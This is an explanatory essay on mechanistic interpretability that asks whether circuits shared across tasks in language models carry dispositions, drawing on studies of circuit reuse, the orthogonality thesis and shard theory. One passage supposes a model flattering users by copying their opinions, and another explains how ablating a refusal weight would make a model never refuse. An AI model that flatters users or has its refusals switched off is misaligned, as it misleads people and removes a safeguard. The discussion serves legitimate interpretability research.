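# Are shared, reusable circuits in language models value-neutral or value-laden?

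## What are the parts of a language model, and how does training change them?

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer. Engineers specify a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical weights, rather than writing the model's rules themselves, and they only partly understand the resulting system. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these systems by measuring and altering what happens inside the network as it produces an answer.

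Researchers keep finding that a language model uses the same internal parts for many different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), for instance, reports heavy overlap even between the parts used for unrelated tasks. These shared parts might be value-neutral, serving helpful and harmful ends equally well, or value-laden, tilting the model's choices toward, for example, deference, caution, or malice. The distinction matters for safety because it bears on what developers change when they train a model to behave well.

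### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers; the later GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains each step in full.

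The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developed the view of it that most later work adopts. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. At layer $\ell$, then, the stream is simply a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

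Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the contributions of layer $k$'s two blocks. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one of them and let the rest of the computation run. All the experimental methods described below depend on this.

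An attention block contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. Each head has two separable parts: one determines which earlier tokens the head reads from, and the other determines what it copies from them and writes to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which detects a pattern. When the stream matches a neuron's input weights, the neuron becomes active and adds its output vector to the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can study or remove separately.

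*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how attention heads in GPT-2 small work together to complete sentences. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers found three heads near the end of the network that attend to "Mary" and write that name into the prediction, and called them Name Mover Heads. To check that these heads copy names in general, they simulated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

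A Name Mover Head copies whichever name it attends to, whether that is Mary or John. A separate group of heads earlier in the network detects that "John" has already appeared twice and suppresses attention to it. This is a simple case of routing, the computation that determines when existing parts are used and which output they lead to. The distinction between a part and its routing will be important when the behaviour is a refusal or a lie.

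Together these heads form a circuit, a small set of connected components that causally produces a behaviour. The name circuit has 26 heads. Although well studied, it is incomplete and failed the hardest tests that Wang and colleagues set for it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance.

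### Features and superposition

A model's components are easy to identify but often hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Much research has therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network on a given input) that stands for a recognisable concept. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty each have a direction. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if activity along it both predicts the presence of the concept and affects the behaviour associated with it.

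The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a model holds more features than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, including one trained to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra ones along directions that were not at right angles to each other. This causes interference, where one feature becoming active looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because neighbours are seldom active at the same moment.

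"Toy Models of Superposition" firmly establishes its result in small models, but describes it as unclear how much of that result carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. Whatever its cause, polysemanticity makes it harder to tell whether two tasks share machinery. If removing a neuron damages both tasks, they may need the same computation, or two unrelated features may merely overlap in that neuron.

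The usual tool for pulling features apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of coefficients $c$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up feature directions in the proportions that $c$ gives. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, training minimises

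$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. One of the features they found responds to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s". *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the same two-part objective at a far larger scale. The method has a known weakness, however. According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often have fewer than half their features in common. A feature from an autoencoder is thus one workable description of the activations among several, and a claim about what it does needs an intervention to back it up.

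### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what the model can no longer do. A crude method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with random names. If the behaviour breaks down, the component was necessary for it, at least on the inputs tested.

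Ablation can overstate or understate a component's role in a task. Removing any large set of components does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and make-up. A component may also be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for every task, in which case ablating it reveals little about that task in particular. And a behaviour may survive ablation even though the removed component normally contributes to it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, other heads that normally play no part in the task took over the copying. This backup is usually partial, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an estimate that it restores about 70% of the lost effect.

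Activation patching is more selective than deleting an activation, because the researcher replaces it with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. The researcher then measures how far the answer has moved from "Rome" to "Paris". Repeating this across the network shows which parts handle the landmark's identity. Parts that track the language of the sentence do not show up, because both prompts are in English. The replacement can also come from a different model, such as the same network before safety training.

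Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. If an output needs both component A and component B, breaking A alone ruins the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back because B is still wrong. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but breaking A alone has no visible effect. Researchers who run only one of the two tests can therefore miss parts of a circuit.

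Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment. Even a successful patch along a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can combine two unrelated components, one that tracks the concept but does not affect the output, and one that affects the output but does not normally carry the concept. Patching along the combined direction changes the answer as the researcher hoped, though the model does not normally compute the answer that way.

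Steering adds a direction to the activations and leaves everything else in place. A common recipe takes the average activation over examples that show some behaviour, subtracts the average over examples that do not, and uses the difference $v$ as the steering direction. While the model runs, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is now the strength of the push. If the output shifts reliably, the direction has a causal influence on the behaviour. That is a weaker finding than it may look. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering direction can disturb several features at once or work through pathways that the model does not otherwise use, and that a direction which works on one set of prompts may fail on another. A direction that makes a model write cruel replies shows that the model can be pushed into cruelty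 from that point. Whether the same direction is at work when the model is cruel unprompted takes further evidence.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document in almost any style, but it has not been trained to act as an assistant. Developers often divide this phase into stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists pretraining, then midtraining, then an extension to longer texts. All training after that is called post-training.

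Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The data changes, but the training objective is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in its outline of one standard recipe.

The next stage draws on comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on people's preferences and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the reward model, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), to the same prompt $x$:

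$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the same ratio in the reference copy. The formula has no term for circuits or features, so any internal change that shifts the probabilities in the right direction lowers the loss. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how such training changes the model's internal machinery.

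Reinforcement learning often comes last. The model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the scoring rule is a fixed program that checks, for example, whether the answer to a math problem is correct. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training sequence for the conversational version of Olmo 3: supervised fine-tuning (first on worked reasoning, then on instructions), DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other developers use different orders. The open model Apertus 1.5, for example, has reinforcement learning before DPO. Developers generally mix safety training into the other stages by including refusals and careful answers in the examples, the preference pairs and the rewards. For smaller changes, researchers often use low-rank adapters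 (LoRA), which keep the original weights frozen and train only a pair of small matrices whose product is added to those weights.

Some developers release a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can track changes from one stage to the next. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models with their post-trained versions, three of them stage by stage, and argues that post-training changes how models use the information they represent. It leaves open whether this also applies to models' conduct, particularly the behaviour that safety training is meant to produce.

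When many tasks depend on the same components or features, do those shared parts carry dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to choose one kind of action over another? Does safety training change the shared parts themselves, or only when the model uses them and what effects they have?

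## What would make a component value-neutral or value-laden?

People use "value-laden" in at least four senses, and a shared component can be value-laden in one sense and neutral in another. Two examples help distinguish these senses. One is a copying head, such as the Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The other is a harm detector, a hypothetical feature whose activity rises when a request could get somebody hurt.

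### Content, tilt, origin and inseparability

A component may be value-laden because it represents something evaluative. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, from its content, what that state is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" for both a direction in the activations (the vehicle) and the property it represents (the content). The harm detector's vehicle is a direction like any other, but its content is evaluative because it is about harm. The copying head has no evaluative content because it carries a name, "Mary" or "John", without any judgment about either person.

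A component's evaluative content is a poor guide to how the model will behave. A pharmacist and a poisoner both need to recognise a lethal dose, and an accurate harm detector would be as useful to a model that writes threats as to one that declines to write them. Deciding what the content is can also be complicated. Williams and colleagues ask whether a representation gets its content from the inputs that activate it or from the behaviour it produces. On the first view, the detector represents harm. On the second, if the detector's only effect is to make the model refuse, it may be better labelled "request to be refused", which already contains a recommendation. Researchers who name a feature after the texts that activate it are in effect taking the first view.

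A component may also tilt the model's choices when it is active. The harm detector is value-laden in this sense if more activity makes refusal more likely across many kinds of request, and neutral if the same activity leads to a refusal in one setting and a more effective threat in another. The copying head is neutral in this sense because it favours no name over another. To make a component value-laden, a tilt must be evaluative as well as consistent. The apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found consistently makes a following "s" more likely, but this would not count as a disposition toward anything good or bad.

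A component can inherit a slant from its training data without tending to choose one kind of action over another. If the training texts describe threats against one group as harmful more often than identical threats against another, the detector will probably inherit the gap, even in a model that uses it only to count threats in an archive of letters. A copying head could also be slanted if it copied common names more reliably than rare ones. The finished weights alone aren't enough to establish a component's origin, which requires a comparison with models trained on different data.

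Finally, a component may be impossible to separate from a disposition. If every attempt to remove a model's caution also destroyed its ability to recognise danger, the two would be inseparable in practice. Even a copying head could be inseparable from flattery. A model that flatters users by repeating their opinions has to copy those opinions, so ablating its copying heads would reduce the flattery, but it would also ruin the model's ability to quote a contract accurately. The heads are necessary for this kind of flattery, but they don't make the model inclined to flatter.

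Whether two functions can be separated also depends on how a researcher divides up the network. Williams and colleagues argue against assuming that a network has one true decomposition. Their example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder produces coarser or finer features depending on its settings, with no principled way to choose between them. A researcher's failure to separate two functions is therefore evidence about the particular parts and tools they used.

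Of the four senses, tilt matters most for safety and is the one that fits the word "disposition". "Value-laden" can also describe explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls explanations value-laden because the best one depends on what its user wants to do. Someone planning a crude intervention needs less detail than someone who must guarantee a model's performance. Two teams can therefore have good reasons to describe the same circuit differently, even if the circuit itself has no tilt.

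### Arguments that the parts are neutral

The best-known argument for separating ability from aims concerns whole agents. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate aims can be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. One argument for the thesis draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact about the world and still want only to count grains of sand.

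The orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Bostrom notes that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief, might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs, or might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. But his claim is about what is logically possible, and he says explicitly that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goals easy to build. An agent with neutral planning machinery and a separate goal is therefore possible, but the argument does not show whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, tends to produce one.

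Critics of the orthogonality thesis have pointed to this gap. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* credits Jessica Taylor with the view that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor gives the example of reinforcement learning in Minecraft. Rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and collecting resources works much better, even though those are not the goal. Some goals therefore suit a given learning method better than others. A goal also takes less to encode if the network can express it with parts it already has than if it needs new ones.

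Taylor accepts that some architecture might be orthogonal, and the post Taylor was commenting on concludes that Bostrom's thesis mostly survives. The objection does not refute the thesis, but it does mean that no claim about the components of a trained model follows directly from it.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, comes closer to such a claim. His proposal, "just retarget the search", assumes that an AI system has internal concepts matching the ones people care about and a general-purpose search process that can be pointed at different goals. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers would find the concept they want the system to pursue, find the search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. The search itself would be fully value-neutral, and its target would determine the system's aims.

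Most of the debate under the post is about whether efficient search can be this independent of its goal. One commenter cites Stockfish, a chess engine that speeds up its search with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns instead could keep the search but would have to discard those rules and recompute its table of endgames from scratch. Another commenter makes the same point about A*, a route-finding algorithm that decides which path to try next using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance. A powerful heuristic may be so specific to one goal that it becomes useless when the goal changes.

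Wentworth replies that systems can generate heuristics as they need them. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and the same estimate works for any pair of points. This heuristic depends on the environment, not the goal. He also points out that people take on very different jobs and work out how to do them. The critic who raised A* eventually grants that a system might work this way, but still expects trained systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search in a minor role.

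I find no knockdown argument on either side.

However, the exchange shows what a value-laden capability would be: a component that seems to be a plain skill, such as judging positions, but works only toward one goal.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that no technological artifact can contain values. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument from two premises, that values in an artifact would have to be empirically identifiable and that they are not. Pitt asks which number on an overpass's blueprint is the value. In the finished structure he sees bricks and pavement, and asks "where are the values", what colour they are and how much they weigh. The same challenge readily applies to a language model, whose weights are billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a value.

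Pitt defines a value as an endorsement that motivates action. Miller objects that this risks begging the question, because bricks cannot endorse anything. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also distinguishes a value, such as fairness, from the act of endorsing it. His main reply is that Pitt describes artifacts in purely physical terms and so omits their functions, which people can identify by observation. The same reply works for neural networks. No single weight is recognizable as caution, but a researcher can find out what activates a component and what changes when it is removed.

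According to Miller, an artifact embodies a value when its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A copying head fails the last condition because copying is useful for almost everything, and so does a harm detector that also helps a model summarise crime reports. A component whose only use was to produce refusals would meet that condition.

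### Arguments that values are built in

Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) gave the standard example of a value-laden artifact. Winner argued that Robert Moses, who planned New York's roads and parks, built some two hundred overpasses on Long Island low so that buses could not pass beneath them. This would make it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, to reach the beaches. On this account, the discrimination lies in the height of the bridges and continues after Moses is gone, whatever later drivers intend.

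Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, calls the story counterfactual, since buses could reach the beaches by many other roads. He also draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour for a more general objection, that "the power of things does not lie in themselves" but in how they are connected with other things. A low bridge blocks a luxury coach as well as a city bus, so it keeps out the poor only where the poor travel by bus and the rich by car. Applied to a network, the objection is that a component's tilt may depend entirely on the components that read its output.

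Heyndels points out that the historical dispute does not rescue the strong neutrality thesis, because that thesis says artifacts cannot embody values, so even a possible counterexample defeats it. This is fair, but it helps little with language models, where the interesting question is which actual components tilt choices. Circuits also differ from bridges in how they come about. In Winner's account, Moses had an intention, whereas developers choose data and a training objective without designing the circuits that result. A circuit is more like a path that walkers wear into a field, which Heyndels mentions as a disputed case of an artifact. His view that harmful functions can make a technology value-laden even when nobody intended them fits circuits better than Winner's account does.

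Shard theory gives a reason to expect values throughout a trained system. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values. As *Shard theory is it true for humans* summarises it, values are "sets of contextually activated heuristics" that grow out of experience. A baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move toward it, then to model where it might be, because each step has led to juice. The skill of finding the pouch and the motivation to seek it develop together. If AI systems learn from reward in a similar way, their decisions may come from many context-bound tendencies acting together, rather than from a neutral search process with a separately specified goal.

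A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans* accepts the theory for very basic reinforcement learners but wonders whether larger systems that run for longer would form higher-level goals. Language models pose a more immediate difficulty for the theory because they acquire most of their machinery in pretraining, from text by writers with every kind of aim, before any reward for good conduct. If a component helps to predict both kind and cruel letters, pretraining gives it little bias towards either. Shard theory would then be a better account of what reinforcement learning adds than of the shared machinery underneath.

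### A refusal in one line of arithmetic

Joerges's objection raises a problem that a small example makes precise. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the score $s$ is positive:

$$s = w\,h - 0.5$$

Here $h$ is the output of the harm detector and $w$ is its weight in the refusal decision. Before safety training, a dangerous request gives $h = 0.9$, and $w$ is 0.3. The score is $0.3 \times 0.9 - 0.5 = -0.23$, so the model complies. It has detected the harm, but $w$ is too small to produce a refusal.

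Training now has to make the score positive, say 0.4. It can raise $w$ to 1.0, which changes the routing, or raise $h$ to 3.0, which changes the detector, or raise both by smaller amounts. The last column of the table shows the score when a researcher patches the detector's old output of 0.9 into the trained model.

| | $w$ | $h$ | $s$ | $s$ with the old $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
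| Routing changed | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Detector changed | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Both changed | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

All three trained models refuse the request with the same score. If the change to the detector multiplies its output by the same factor on every request, testing refusals can't distinguish the models, because only the product $wh$ affects the decision. The patch can distinguish them, because the old output brings back the old behaviour where training changed the detector but makes no difference where it changed the routing.

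Behavioural tests can still help when the change is less uniform. Suppose training added 2.1 to the detector's output on every request. A harmless request with $h = 0.1$ would then score $0.3 \times 2.2 - 0.5 = 0.16$, and the model would refuse it. The model with changed routing would score the same request at −0.4 and answer it. Many refusals of harmless requests would therefore suggest that the detector had changed, though other faults could cause them too.

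In the row where both changed, restoring the old $h$ lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.04, but the model still refuses, so a researcher who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the detector had not changed. The reverse patch, putting the new $h$ of 1.5 into the old model, raises the score from −0.23 to −0.05, and the model still complies. Training raised the score by 0.63 in all. The detector's share of that is 0.36 by the first patch and 0.18 by the second. Neither is the single correct share, because the two changes multiply each other.

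The two kinds of training also have different side effects. If another part of the model multiplies the detector's output by 0.5 to rate how dangerous a chemical is, changing the routing leaves that rating at 0.45, while changing the detector raises it to 1.5. Retraining a shared component for one purpose can therefore disrupt every other task that uses it.

Real models are messier. A harm detector's output is a pattern across many numbers, and training may change the direction that encodes harm. The trained model might then be unable to use the old pattern, and refusals would disappear because of the mismatch. A patch also locates a change at a point in the computation, but the cause may be earlier in the network, so the detector's output might change even if its own weights haven't. Experiments are needed to determine how refusal works in real models, and the arithmetic suggests what they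 should measure.

### Four tests

*Does the component serve opposite ends?* In the formula, raising $h$ by one unit changes the refusal score by $w$, and nothing about $h$ determines whether $w$ is positive or negative. Another model could use the same detector to choose the most hurtful insult. If ablating a component impairs helpful and harmful tasks about equally, and impairs both more than ablating a random set of the same size does, that supports neutrality. The sizes of the effects matter because a component could contribute a little to kindness and much more to cruelty.

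*Does its effect keep its sign across contexts?* Suppose $w$ is 1.0 when a user asks for instructions and −0.2 when a user asks for a villain's speech. Steering the detector upward then encourages refusal in the first case and discourages it in the second, so the tilt comes from whatever sets $w$. This is a numerical version of Latour's point about connections. If the effect has the same sign in chats, stories, code and several languages, it is reasonable to call the component value-laden. An average across contexts is not enough, because two strong and opposite effects can cancel out. Heyndels describes a similar weak neutrality thesis, on which artifacts embody values that always conflict and offset each other, but he doubts that summing values this way makes sense. Shard theory predicts that effects are strong in settings resembling training and weak elsewhere, a pattern that tests on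 one kind of prompt would miss.

*Does swapping the component between models move the behaviour?* This test shows where training made its change, but not whether the component is value-laden. It needs patches in both directions and a continuous measure such as the refusal score, for the reasons in the last row of the table. A detector can already tilt a model toward caution in every context before safety training, and pass through that training unchanged. In the example, $w$ is already positive (0.3) before training, so the untrained model leans toward refusal as harm increases, although it refuses only once $h$ passes about 1.67. Persona accounts of misbehaviour similarly depend on the possibility that fine-tuning brings out a character the base model could already play.

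*Can researchers remove the disposition alone?* Setting $w$ to zero fixes the score at −0.5, so the model never refuses, but the part that rates chemicals still works. Setting $h$ to zero also stops all refusals, but it disables the chemical rating too. A researcher who tried only the second intervention would wrongly conclude that caution and knowledge of danger are inseparable, because the two can be separated one step downstream. A clean removal is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one, provided that the disposition does not return through backup components and that the tests of other abilities are broad enough to detect any damage.

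## How much machinery do different tasks share?

A component can serve opposite purposes only if more than one task depends on it. Researchers have found that tasks share anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their components, depending largely on what the researchers count as a component and how they look for it.

### Induction heads and the name circuit

The best-documented shared part is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Vel Tarrin and later repeats "Vel". A head in an early layer has already recorded, at the position of "Tarrin", that "Vel" came just before it. The induction head uses that record to find "Tarrin" and copy it into the prediction. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described this two-step mechanism in 2022.

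The mechanism works even on meaningless text. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five open Pythia models five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time.

Induction heads are also part of the name circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They detect the repeated name, together with duplicate-token heads, and inhibition heads then write a signal that makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to that name.

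### A second task for the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the name circuit is useful for other tasks. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which is tiny by current standards, so the study now matters mainly as the first careful test of the idea. They first confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has the same name circuit as the smaller GPT-2 model, with minor differences.

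Each prompt in the second task, Colored Objects, gives a solved example, then lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the answer using path patching, a form of activation patching in which a changed head affects only selected later parts of the model. The mover heads that copy colours are mostly the same ones that copy names. Three "content gatherer" heads supply them with information about which object the question concerns. Blocking these three heads from attending to the question cut accuracy to 35%, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers left it at about 50%. In earlier layers, duplicate-token and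 induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared twice. The two circuits therefore begin and end alike but differ in the middle, where the name circuit marks a word to avoid and the colour circuit marks a word to find.

Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, the name and colour circuits share 25 of 32, or 78%. Of the other seven, four are only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit. The same researchers found much less overlap with the circuit for an unrelated task, completing a date range with a later year. Of that circuit's 18 components, three are also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit.

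The four heads missing from the colour circuit are the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave an accuracy of 81.5%.

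This intervention required knowing the wrong answers, so the gain does not show that the model could have fixed itself. Better evidence comes from the mover heads downstream, which paid less attention to the wrong colours and promoted the right one about three times as strongly, as expected from the name circuit. The machinery for choosing between candidates was already in place and worked on the new task once it received a useful signal, which suggests that the model's errors occurred largely because this machinery was not receiving one.

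Other studies have found shared components in related tasks. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), Lan, Torr and Barez identified a sub-circuit in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B that helps to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. It detects the members of a sequence and predicts the next one, and it also affects performance on Spanish number words and arithmetic word problems. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), Mondorf, Wold and Plank found that similar string-editing operations had overlapping circuits, which they could combine to carry out more complex edits.

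Attention heads found on artificial prompts can also matter for ordinary language. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in one Pythia model using strings that varied only in the number and order of two symbols. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, some implying an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

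Most of these comparisons involve similar tasks, so we should expect some overlap. A stricter test includes tasks with little in common.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani ran that test on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each: the base models Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

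For each task they took 1,000 prompts and paired each prompt $x$ with an altered prompt $x'$ that has a different answer. Patching every component separately would be slow, so they estimated the effects with an attribution method. The basic estimate for component $c$ is

$$\hat{e}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The first factor measures how much the activation changes between the two prompts, and the second how sensitive the answer is to such a change. One of the two methods they used, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over five points between the prompts. The other, RelP, replaces it with a signal that preserves the total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer.

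The top 10% of components for a prompt form that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every component that appears in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

High reuse means that the model relies on much the same parts from one prompt to the next within a task. To compare tasks $A$ and $B$, Li and Subramani used the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either:

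$$J(S^A, S^B) = \frac{|S^A \cap S^B|}{|S^A \cup S^B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. In the GPT-2 Medium study, the circuits shared 25 out of 32 heads, an index of 0.78. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's parts would score about 0.05.

The specificity gap measures whether a circuit matters more to its own task than other circuits do. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when researchers ablate task $B$'s circuit, then with six tasks

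$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and ablating any one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than circuits for other tasks, such as answering science questions.

The researchers took these measurements for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and again for single MLP neurons. The table shows median reuse, then the average gap in percentage points under two kinds of ablation.

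| Unit | Method | Reuse | Gap, activations set to zero | Gap, activations set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

At the level of heads and blocks, a model uses much the same parts for every prompt in a task, but those parts are barely specific to the task. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. These circuits still matter, since ablating one lowers accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, by 56% of the model's normal accuracy. With RelP, the difference is only 11%. Because RelP's circuits matter so little, the small gap between them is weaker evidence of sharing than the EAP-IG result.

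The EAP-IG gap is close to zero in both base models and in their instruction-tuned versions, so this kind of sharing does not require assistant training. The comparison does not show whether training changed what the shared parts do.

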